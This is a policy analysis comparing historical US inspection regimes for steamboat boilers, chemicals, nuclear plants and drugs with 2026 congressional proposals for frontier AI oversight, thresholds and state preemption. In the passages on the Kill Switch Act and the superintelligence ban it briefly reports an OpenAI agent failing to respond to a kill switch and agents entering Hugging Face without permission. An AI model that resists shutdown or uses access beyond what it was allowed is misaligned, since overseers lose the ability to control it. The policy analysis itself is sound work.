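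Congress tried again in August 1852, after another series of disasters. The new law required inspectors to test each boiler every year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to a set level. Water hardly compresses, so a boiler that fails this test usually leaks or splits without exploding. For the usual western boiler, the test pressure had to be one and a half times the pressure allowed in service. A new boiler 42 inches across, made of good quarter-inch iron, could run at no more than 110 pounds per square inch, so it had to withstand 165. Inspectors rated other high-pressure boilers by comparing their strength with this standard. They could apply the standard without knowing which theory of explosions was right.

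Local federal officials now chose one hull inspector and one boiler inspector for each main port, with the Treasury secretary's approval, and the government paid them. The president appointed nine supervising inspectors, at $1,500 a year, who met annually to make rules and could have a negligent local inspector removed. Inspectors licensed engineers and pilots for a year at a time, could summon witnesses, and could order repairs between annual inspections. Engineers had to report defects to the inspectors or lose their licences, and holding down a safety valve became a crime.

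John G. Burke, in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), treated these laws as a turning point, when explosions persuaded Americans to accept federal control over private business. Mashaw (2008), in *Administration and "The Democracy"*, finds Burke's evidence for earlier constitutional doubts rather weak, and notes that another historian found no such objections in the congressional debates. He agrees that the 1852 system was remarkably modern, but that doesn't establish whether it saved lives.

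The table below pools yearly estimates for the western rivers from Langlois and colleagues. It counts only deaths from boiler explosions, and the distances include travel by passengers and crew.

| Period | Deaths | Person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–38, up to the first act | 735 | 3.0 billion | 25 |
| 1839–52, under the first act | 1,557 | 16.9 billion | 9 |
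| 1853–60, under the second act | 578 | 20.8 billion | 3 |

The death rate fell by about 70% after the 1852 act, but it had also fallen by more than 60% after the 1838 act, which nearly everyone considers a failure, so a simple before-and-after comparison proves little. The economists allowed for the long-term trend, the age of the boats and crowding. They found no detectable effect from the 1838 act, but explosions after 1852 were about 65% less frequent than their model predicted without the 1852 act. When they moved the assumed date of that act back to 1848 or 1850, the effect disappeared.

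Federal research may have done more for safety than federal inspection, but the timing of the fall in explosions suggests that inspection mattered more. The Franklin Institute had finished its experiments by 1836, yet the average yearly explosion rate fell by only about a fifth between 1839–45 and 1846–52. It then fell by more than 70% in the first eight years of the new inspections. Some of that drop probably came from the 1849 reprint and from a separate pump that many owners fitted shortly before 1852. The pump kept water flowing into the boiler while the boat was docked, which removed a common cause of low water. The 36 years of data are not enough to tell how much these other changes contributed.

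The death counts are also uncertain. The estimates imply 111 deaths on the western rivers in 1860, but Osborne, summarizing a report in Scientific American, gives 93 deaths from explosions on all American steamboats in the first eleven months of that year. Collisions killed 308 people in those months, so exploding boilers were by then no longer the main danger.

The inspection service also made mistakes. The Treasury promoted the Evans safety guard, which used a melting alloy to warn engineers of an overheated boiler, and had put it on hundreds of boats by 1855. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) reports that the guard apparently did not work well. Engineers resented losing control of their machinery to it, and their opposition ended its use by the early 1860s. Unlike a pressure limit, which inspectors could check whatever equipment a boat carried, the guard tied the government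 to one invention.

The worst disaster happened under the second act, passed in 1852. On April 27, 1865, the Sultana exploded near Memphis with more than 2,000 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prisons. Its certificate allowed 376 passengers. A few days earlier, a mechanic had put a thin patch on a damaged boiler. Estimates of the dead run from about 1,100 to 1,800. Even by the lowest estimate, the explosion killed far more people than all the explosions on the western rivers from 1853 to 1860 combined. The 1852 act prohibited a boat from carrying more passengers than its certificate allowed, but army officers at Vicksburg had crowded the men aboard. Congress passed another safety act in 1866 and replaced the whole system with a broader law in 1871.

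### Industrial chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to restrict or ban industrial chemicals. To use it, the agency had to show that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" of injury to health or the environment. This required the agency to weigh the harm against the chemical's benefits, the available substitutes and the cost to the economy. The agency then had to choose the "least burdensome" restriction that gave adequate protection.

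About 62,000 chemicals were already in use when the EPA drew up its first inventory, and the act left them on the market without any safety review. The EPA could order a company to test a chemical, but first it had to find either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that it was made in large amounts and reached many people or much of the environment. The EPA therefore struggled to justify ordering tests when it had little data on a chemical. The maker of a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days before starting production but didn't have to test its safety first.

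Asbestos should have been easy to regulate, because researchers had linked it to lung disease and cancer decades before the EPA began work on a rule in 1979. The EPA finished the rule in 1989, ordering companies to phase out almost all asbestos products. Manufacturers sued. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court struck down most of the rule without disputing that asbestos was dangerous. The judges found that the EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing, without working out the costs and benefits of milder options, and had not properly examined whether the substitutes were safe. By the EPA's own figures, some of the product bans would have cost tens of millions of dollars for each life saved.

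The court read the statute strictly, and another panel might have deferred more to the EPA. But Congress had written the words "least burdensome" into the law and told judges to require "substantial evidence" for such rules, a stricter test than agencies usually face. The EPA banned no other existing chemical under this power for the next 25 years.

Steamboat inspectors faced no comparable obstacle. An inspector who refused a certificate had to give his reasons in writing, and the owner could appeal to a supervising inspector, but nobody had to prove that refusing was the cheapest way to make the boat safe. Pierce (2010), in *The Nineteenth Century Administrative State*, describes the system of that period as "relatively lawless but highly effective", and doubts that today's strict judicial review is an improvement. But the older system gave an owner with a sound boat less protection against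 a bad inspector. A modern inspection law would still have to work under strict review.

Congress repaired the chemicals act in 2016 with large majorities from both parties. It removed the "least burdensome" test. The EPA must now ignore cost when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable, and considers it only when choosing a remedy. The agency must also review existing chemicals on a schedule and make a finding on each new chemical before it goes on sale, and it can order tests more easily. In March 2024 it banned the only type of asbestos that companies still imported, and opponents went to court again.

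### Nuclear power and medicines

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and five years before a reactor first generated electricity. The act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave the government a monopoly over reactors and their fuel, so there was no private industry to inspect. A second act in 1954 let companies build and run reactors under licence. It made the commission responsible for both encouraging the new industry and protecting the public from it, and let the commission decide most of what that protection required.

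These duties soon came into conflict. In June 1956 the commission's own safety advisers reported that there was too little information to be sure that a reactor planned near Detroit, later called Fermi 1, could run without endangering the public. The commission withheld the report and in August issued a construction permit, reasoning that the company could settle the open questions before it applied to operate the plant. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal in the reactor blocked the flow of coolant. Part of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt.

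In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, gave licensing and inspection to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and moved research and promotion elsewhere. By then, no accident at a licensed power reactor had killed a member of the public. That is some evidence that the 1954 act worked, although there were few reactors and most had run for only a few years. The commission had a conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, but it is less clear that this did any harm. A similar conflict could arise with AI, because the FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to promote American business, write the rules for licensing safety assessors.

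Congress had a clearer success with medicines. Under a 1938 law, passed after a poisonous liquid antibiotic killed more than 100 people, a company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. If the agency didn't object within a set time, the company could sell it. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the industry since 1959, mainly over prices, but by mid-1962 his bill to tighten the law was in trouble. Then a newspaper reported on thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for better safety data. Both chambers passed amendments tightening the 1938 law without a dissenting vote, and President Kennedy signed them in October.

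The amendments required a company to get the FDA's approval before selling a drug, and to prove through controlled studies that the drug was both safe and effective. Nobody knew at the time how thalidomide damaged an embryo, and researchers did not identify the main protein involved until 2010. Unlike the chemicals act, the amendments also applied to drugs already on sale. The FDA had outside experts review more than 3,000 drugs it had cleared since 1938, and took many that did not work off the market.

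The law had drawbacks too. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that it had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and had done little to keep out ineffective ones. Other economists disputed how much of the decline the law had caused, since the number of new drugs was also falling in other countries. Few people have proposed going back to the old system, but the dispute shows that a rule can be testable and enforceable and still be too strict.

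### Why some of these laws worked

Four things seem to separate the successes from the failures: government-funded independent research, a standard that an official could test, a second attempt, and a disaster that forced Congress to act. The historical evidence is much stronger for the testable standard than for the other three.

The two steamboat acts make the best comparison because they covered the same machines. Both followed a disaster, and the Franklin Institute had finished its research before Congress passed either, so neither factor can explain why only the later act worked. The later act changed the inspection itself by adding a pressure test, government pay for inspectors, and supervisors. Because Congress made these changes together, nobody can say how much each contributed. The 1962 drug amendments also had a testable standard, the controlled study, but the companies paid for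 that research, so federal funding was evidently not essential.

Disasters explain the timing of laws better than their quality. The thalidomide disaster revived a bill that Kefauver's staff had spent years preparing, whereas Congress passed the weak 1838 act within three months of the Moselle explosion. Disasters also don't always lead to laws. *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (Bartrip, 1980) describes how boiler explosions killed many people and led to official inquiries and repeated demands for government action, yet factory owners still faced no general inspection law in the middle of the century. Congress repaired the chemicals act in 2016 even though no single disaster had prompted it to act.

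All four cases had a second attempt, so having one does not distinguish the successes from the failures. The sample is also biased, because people remember laws that Congress eventually fixed. Bartrip repeats another historian's complaint that scholars study successful reforms more than failed ones. These four cases can show that regulating a poorly understood technology is possible, but not how often it works.

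A difference in who had the burden of proof fits the chemicals failure better. Companies needed a certificate to carry passengers by steamboat, a licence to run a reactor and, after 1962, approval to sell a drug. An existing chemical stayed on sale unless the EPA could prove that it should not, which is hard to do when nobody understands the danger well. But the 1838 act also required a certificate, so putting the burden on the company is not enough if officials have no real test to apply.

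The steamboat precedent is weakest for AI on measurement and the pace of change. An inspector could measure pressure, and he knew that a boiler that held 165 pounds was unlikely to burst at 110. AI developers and their critics have not agreed on a comparable measurement. The design of western steamboat engines had also settled by the late 1830s, so a standard written around a 42-inch boiler in 1852 suited most of the boats on the river. Congress could spend 14 years correcting its mistake while the engines stayed much the same. An AI developer would replace its models many times in that period.

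## What do the bills before Congress settle, and what do they leave to others?

Most of the AI bills before Congress specify which companies must be examined and which department is in charge, but not how much risk of a catastrophe is too much. An agency, a private assessor, a judge or a later Congress would have to decide that. The 1838 steamboat act similarly named the boats that needed inspection and left each inspector to decide what a sound boiler was.

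### The main designs

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23, 2026, puts more duties on bigger developers. Any company that trains a model above 10^26 operations must publish a report on each model it releases and tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. A "large" developer, one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past three years, must also publish a safety framework that meets the department's minimum requirements, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does. A "very large" developer, for which those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion, must also retain a licensed assessor.

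A developer counts as large only if it meets both the revenue and the spending test, so a company that raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing would not qualify. If it also kept its models in-house, it would have no release reports to publish, and its only regular duty would be to report incidents. The state laws have a similar gap, because their heaviest duties depend on revenue.

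Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want the government to do the testing itself. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would make developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations join a testing program at the Energy Department and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused, or released a model without taking part, would pay at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no standard that models must pass, so a developer could take part, receive an alarming report and release the model anyway.

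The tests are meant to inform Congress. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Congress can take many years to act on such evidence, as it did after the boiler experiments of the 1830s. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford, who called testing before release important but "not enough" and urged lawmakers to pair it with reports of what goes wrong later. S. 2938 has no standing system for such reports.

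Reuters reported on September 14 that Senate negotiators were discussing a third approach, a "duty of care". The talks were between Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Under this proposal, the commerce secretary could ask developers for evidence that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable.

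Anthropic has a draft of its own, the AEGIS Act. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, which relies on reporting by Politico, describes a system of outside evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as this did not affect their independence. An evaluator who saw a catastrophe coming would have 72 hours to report it, and the department would then have to persuade a federal judge to halt the release. The draft counts only harms that kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, which probably come from California's SB 53.

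| | FRONTIER Act, July text | S. 2938 | Senate talks, September | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger ones | Developers above 10^26 operations | AI companies | AI developers |
| What triggers a duty | Size, a release or an incident | Training or releasing a covered model | A request from the commerce secretary | Periodic evaluation |
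| Who examines | Private auditors, and licensed assessors for the biggest developers | Energy Department | Government auditors | Registered private evaluators |
| Who sets the standard | Congress in outline, then Commerce and the assessors | Nobody yet; the department advises Congress | Undecided | Congress sets the harm thresholds; a judge decides on a halt |
| State law | Bars state rules in three areas | No clause | Not reported, though Cruz wants federal rules to replace a state "patchwork" | Not reported |

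Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, a larger role. His July proposal for a SAFE AI Act would have the institute lead a process for testing and verifying models, and would prohibit software designed to get around a model's safety controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Warner later introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with two other Democrats, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, PYMNTS reports in *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*.

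Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep a technical means of shutting their systems down, and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown once a system had caused certain kinds of catastrophe. Responding to a disaster this way is much easier for officials than predicting one. They could also test the shutdown mechanism, which matters because one OpenAI agent had failed to respond to a kill switch and staff had to stop it by hand, according to Tom's Hardware. But a developer can't switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

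Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress itself to decide which AI to ban. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring, the criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission, and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. The scope of the ban depends heavily on whether a model must meet every criterion. If one were enough, the ban would cover models that already exist, since OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face without permission in July.

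### The 10^26 line

Both the FRONTIER Act and S. 2938 use training compute to decide who is covered. For a language model, a good approximation is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where the parameters are the model's weights and the tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

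By the formula, training a model with 5×10^11 parameters on 3×10^13 tokens takes 6 × 5×10^11 × 3×10^13 = 9×10^25 operations. That is 10% below the 10^26 threshold, so neither bill covers the model. If the developer then adds 2×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding, the total rises to 1.1×10^26. The FRONTIER Act then covers the model, because its definition counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run. S. 2938 refers only to the computing power with which a system "was trained". The developer could argue that this means the original run, but that would be a poor reading, since reinforcement learning is also training.

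Reinforcement learning also makes the count harder to check. Much of its computing generates the model's attempts, and the rest adjusts the weights. If half of the 2×10^25 operations went into attempts and the developer left them out, the total would be exactly 10^26, and the bill covers only models with a total "greater than" that. The text seems to include the attempts, but a regulation would have to settle the question. The count also depends on the model's design. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. If the model in the example used a tenth of its parameters at a time, its original training would take 9×10^24 operations.

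The bigger problem is that the threshold stays fixed while training becomes more efficient. If, for example, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, then after three years a developer could match today's 10^26 model with 1.25×10^25 operations, an eighth of the threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would let more companies cross 10^26 with models that had become ordinary. A fixed threshold would therefore miss some dangerous models and cover some harmless ones.

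The FRONTIER Act allows officials to correct only one of these errors. Its rules would come from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could "increase" the threshold but, under the bill's text, could not lower it. Yet the bill also tells the Under Secretary to set the threshold where it best captures the models that pose catastrophic risk, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are mainly a reason to lower it. The clause also refers to "subsection (l) of section 2", although the definitions in section 2 have numbers instead of letters. A court would probably overlook that mistake but still hold the Under Secretary to the word "increase".

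S. 2938 allows its compute threshold to be raised or lowered, or replaced with a definition that doesn't use compute. The energy secretary proposes the change, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution, which needs both chambers and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. That is nearly as hard as passing a new law. If Congress did nothing for five years, both bills would leave the same small but dangerous models uncovered.

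There is a reasonable case for limiting officials' power to move the line, because a company below it can then plan on staying outside the law, and an agency can't extend its own reach to small firms and university labs. But the Congressional Review Act of 1996 already lets Congress cancel a new regulation by joint resolution, and a minority in the Senate can't filibuster the vote. Congress could let the Under Secretary move the line in either direction, subject to that check. A change would then take effect unless Congress cancelled it, whereas S. 2938 requires Congress to approve it.

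### When benefits must outweigh catastrophic risks

Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed assessors judge whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. That is more of a standard than S. 2938 offers, but two competent assessors applying it could disagree about the same model.

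Suppose a model will bring $20 billion in benefits over the next year, and the worst realistic outcome is an engineered epidemic costing $10 trillion in deaths and damage. These numbers are invented.

| | Chance of the epidemic in a year | Expected loss | Benefits | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor A | 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $20 billion | acceptable |
| Assessor B | 1 in 200 | $50 billion | $20 billion | not acceptable |

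The verdict changes at a yearly probability of 1 in 500. To show with 95% confidence that the probability was below that figure, the assessors would need about 1,500 years of similar use without an epidemic. They would instead have to combine estimates for separate steps, such as how many people would try, how much the model would help them, how often they would succeed in making the pathogen and how often it would spread. If B's figure were a little under three times A's at each of those four steps, their results would differ fiftyfold, even if neither had made a mistake.

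They could also disagree about how to count benefits. Suppose both put the chance at 1 in 1,000, for an expected loss of $10 billion. A counts the full $20 billion in benefits and passes the model. B points out that users could get most of those benefits from a rival's model, counts only the $2 billion that this model adds, and fails it. The bill doesn't specify which comparison to make.

The FRONTIER Act's standard sets no upper limit on risk. If a model were expected to bring $2 trillion a year in benefits, its developer could accept up to a one-in-five yearly chance of the $10 trillion epidemic and still pass. The standard also doesn't clearly require cheap precautions once the benefits outweigh the risks. On A's figures, a $10 million safeguard that halved the risk would save an expected $500 million, but the model is already acceptable without it. American negligence law would probably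 require the safeguard, because it usually requires precautions that cost less than the expected harm they would prevent. If courts read the Senate's "reasonable steps" the same way, it would require more in this case than the FRONTIER Act's standard, even though it sounds vaguer.

The bill's defenders can answer that an assessor who read "ensure" strictly could require the benefits to outweigh the risk even on a pessimistic estimate. They can also point out that the Under Secretary must issue minimum requirements for assessments, and could use them to tell assessors which benefits to count and how to treat uncertainty. Those instructions would reduce the disagreement but not remove it. If the Under Secretary left those choices open, a developer would have a reason to hire the more lenient of two licensed assessors.

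An unfavourable verdict would also have less force than the standard implies. The bill penalizes a developer for failing to hire an assessor, refusing access or withholding the required reports, but not for failing the standard. The developer would have 14 days to describe its planned corrections, the assessor would state whether they were adequate, and the developer would publish a redacted report. The Under Secretary's regulations must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", but that phrase appears among the rules for assessors, so it is unclear whether it gives any power over developers. The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order if the danger were imminent. Otherwise, publicity might be the main sanction.

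### How much Congress may leave to an agency

Congress can let an agency make many of these choices, but since 2024 it has needed to be clearer about which ones. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about whether a federal agency could make herring boat operators pay for onboard monitors when the statute did not clearly authorize the charge. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. But when Congress has given an agency the job of defining a term or filling in details, judges should respect that delegation and check that the agency stayed within its limits and gave sound reasons.

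The FRONTIER Act clearly delegates some decisions, such as setting minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but it doesn't expressly let the Under Secretary decide which benefits count in the balance. If a developer challenged a rule on that point, a court could adopt its own reading of "anticipated benefits". Estimates of how likely an epidemic is would be safer from challenge, because courts still review findings of fact with some deference. Congress could avoid much of the litigation by adding that the Under Secretary may define the terms of the balance by regulation. However, the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the rulemaking authority in the July bill as "narrow".

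The bill's fees could lead to a dispute like the one over herring. The bill authorizes fees from large developers, but only enough to cover the cost of the registration scheme. An Under Secretary who tried to charge developers for the rest of the office's work would probably lose in court.

The major questions doctrine adds another limit. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency could use an old power to restructure how the country generates electricity. The doctrine mostly constrains agencies that stretch existing statutes, so it gives Congress a reason to legislate on AI and would not block a new law that states its powers plainly. It would still matter where the law was vague. For example, the Under Secretary could not safely turn the power to set "minimum requirements" for frameworks into a rule that every model needs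 a licence before release.

The Constitution also limits how much lawmaking power Congress can hand over, but the Supreme Court rarely enforces that limit. It has struck down statutes for giving the executive too much power in only two cases, both in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), challengers attacked a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for rural areas, schools and the poor, partly because Congress had set no cap on what the Federal Communications Commission could collect. The Court upheld the fund six to three because Congress had given the commission enough guidance by telling it to raise a "sufficient" amount for defined purposes. A requirement that benefits outweigh defined catastrophic risks would probably pass the same test, however hard it is to apply.

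That case also matters for private assessors. A private company calculated how much money the fund needed, and the challengers argued that the company was exercising government power. The Court disagreed because the company worked under the commission, which made the final decision. The FRONTIER Act's assessors would be in a similar position, since the Under Secretary licenses them and only the commerce secretary can suspend a model. If Congress made assessors' verdicts binding to fix the weakness described above, it would need to let officials review them. Otherwise, the law would be more open to constitutional challenge.

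### State law

Section 9 of the July bill prohibits states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing or incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect children and control their own purchases. Trahan's office says the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. But California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 aren't "new".

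The ban on incident-reporting laws is also broader than the federal duty that would replace them, because it covers incidents involving any "AI model" and the duty applies only to frontier models. Under a plain reading, if someone stole the weights of the 9×10^25 model described earlier, the FRONTIER Act would not require its developer to report the theft, and no state could specifically require AI developers to report it either.

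Supporters of preemption want one set of rules. At the December 1 panel, Schruers argued that conflicting state requirements are especially costly for small businesses, according to Keith. His trade association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. The argument is also about state AI laws in general, of which legislatures enacted 131 in 2025. Section 9 targets only a handful of frontier safety laws that apply mainly to very large companies, so overriding them would do little for small businesses.

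A better argument for federal rules on catastrophic risk is that an engineered epidemic would not stop at a state border, and few states can hire people who understand both AI and biological weapons. Reports from fifty separate state systems would also be hard to compare. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah who opposes broad preemption, accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. These reasons support a strong federal law, but they don't show that Congress should stop states from going further.

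Opponents distrust the exchange that Congress is offering. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). More than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress in a letter to remove that clause (Axios, 2026, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*). Lieu and the other leaders of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Tech Policy Press, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The July bill covers fewer subjects, but its ban on state laws has no expiry date.

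The dispute doesn't follow party lines in the states. Fiefia's bill, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February the White House called it "unfixable", and it died in the Utah Senate after clearing a House committee without dissent. This shows that the administration can sometimes stop a state bill without any power to override state law. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia later beat a sitting Republican senator in a June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. He plans to bring the bill back.

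In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law based on notices to the public. No court had yet ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast.

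A coalition of 20 groups proposed a compromise in a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The groups asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Trahan adopted the idea of a minimum in the summary of her reworked bill, released on November 19.

A minimum of this kind makes it easier to correct a weak federal law, but it is hard to apply when a state law is stricter in one respect and looser in another. New York's law, for example, covers a company with $600 million in annual revenue that has spent $800 million on AI over three years. The July bill's framework duties don't cover that company, because it hasn't spent $1 billion. But the July bill requires audits of bigger companies, which New York's law doesn't. If courts compared whole laws, they would have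 to decide which of the two protects people more. Comparing one duty at a time would be simpler, and Congress could write that into the bill. Companies would still face some of the variation that Schruers objects to, but they would know the lowest standard they had to meet everywhere.

### Prospects in the new Congress

All of these bills lapse on January 3, and committee work on any that are reintroduced will start over. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, according to Lau and colleagues. Democrats will also control the Senate, so Thune will lose control of the floor and Cruz will lose control of the Commerce Committee. The duty-of-care talks therefore can't continue on the same terms.

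Trahan's reworked FRONTIER Act is the most likely starting point in the House. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that it would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. According to a release carried by Targeted News Service on November 19, the full text would follow later, but it had not appeared by the end of the month. Until it is published, nobody can tell whether the new version fixes the one-way threshold or defines which benefits count.

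Democrats have other plans to choose from. Axios predicted in June that a Democratic House would prefer the party's own framework to Trahan's deal with Obernolte. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has published a framework that would require developers to report safety incidents promptly, including loss of control over an agent. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, will enter the House in January with proposals for independently verified safety standards and whistleblower protection. Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to ban self-improving models until federal safeguards exist. These plans have enough in common for a compromise, especially on incident reports, but they could compete for the same committees' time.

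President Trump is the larger obstacle. On September 14 he said that the government's existing powers over technology companies were adequate, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign new rules. Preemption also makes a deal harder. The White House and much of the industry want a single national standard more than anything else from Congress, so a bill that overrode state laws would give Trump a reason to sign it. Trahan's new version removes most of that reason in order to keep the support of Democrats and state officials. A bill acceptable to both sides might override state rules on a narrow subject, such as the format and deadline of incident reports, and leave audits to the states.

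Public pressure could change what Congress is willing to do. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that includes measures to protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. The vote shows that senators of both parties will act on costs that constituents can see on their electricity bills, which is easier than agreeing on how to measure catastrophic risk.

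## How does the government inspect other dangerous technologies, and does the comparison hold?

Congress could draw on existing inspection programs when designing one for AI. Officials inspect nuclear plants, aircraft makers and banks, and an international agency checks countries' stocks of uranium and plutonium. AI is most like banking, where examiners also check something intangible that changes daily. It is least like nuclear material, because inspectors can measure a quantity of plutonium but can't tell how many copies of a model exist by examining its weights.

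### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept its own staff inside power plants since the late 1970s. According to the NRC, each plant has at least two resident inspectors, and in 2022 there were about 150 in total, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. On an ordinary day an inspector might visit the control room, read the operators' log, watch a test of a pump and ask employees whether anything worries them. Some inspectors come from the Navy's nuclear programme and others from the industry or straight from college. All must pass an exam before a board of at least three people. They can stay at one plant for no more than seven years, which helps keep them independent of the people they watch.

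The inspectors check whether the plant complies with its licence, which sets limits on measurable things such as coolant leaks, and with the NRC's general rules. A plant's staff write several thousand reports a year about conditions that need attention, so inspectors can't look at everything and concentrate on the equipment that matters most for public safety.

The regulation, as published on FindLaw, gives NRC inspectors "immediate unfettered access", equal to that of regular employees, once they have shown identification and met the security and radiation rules. The operator must also give them a rent-free office, and its employees may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The NRC can fine an operator or order it to shut a plant down, but it rarely orders shutdowns. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) reports that the NRC issued one enforcement order to close an operating plant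 in its first 28 years, in 1987, after finding control room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

The best-known failure of this system happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers were repairing a cracked tube in the lid of the reactor vessel when the tube tipped sideways. More than six inches of steel should have held it in place, but boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through the steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the pressurized water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

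Inspectors worked at the site throughout the four or more years that the leak went undetected. The senior resident inspector learned in spring 2000 that boric acid had built up on the lid, but he did not tell his supervisor or follow it up, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*. GAO found that the inspectors did not know what such deposits could mean. A few people elsewhere in the NRC did know, because tests had shown that a leak of this kind could dissolve about four inches of steel a year. The NRC had also inspected the plant less because it had rated the owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer.

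By the autumn of 2001 the NRC knew enough to be concerned, and it had asked the owners of similar reactors to check for cracks by December 31, which meant shutting down. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its refuelling stop at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant but then agreed to let it run until mid-February. Their estimate of the risk of waiting did not account for uncertainty, yet it still exceeded the level the agency normally accepted. GAO could not judge whether the decision was reasonable, because the NRC had no guidance for shutdown decisions and had recorded little of its reasoning. The agency replied that its guidance was sufficient and that it must rely heavily on operators for complete and accurate information. FirstEnergy later paid more than $33 million in fines and penalties, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse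 Incident*.

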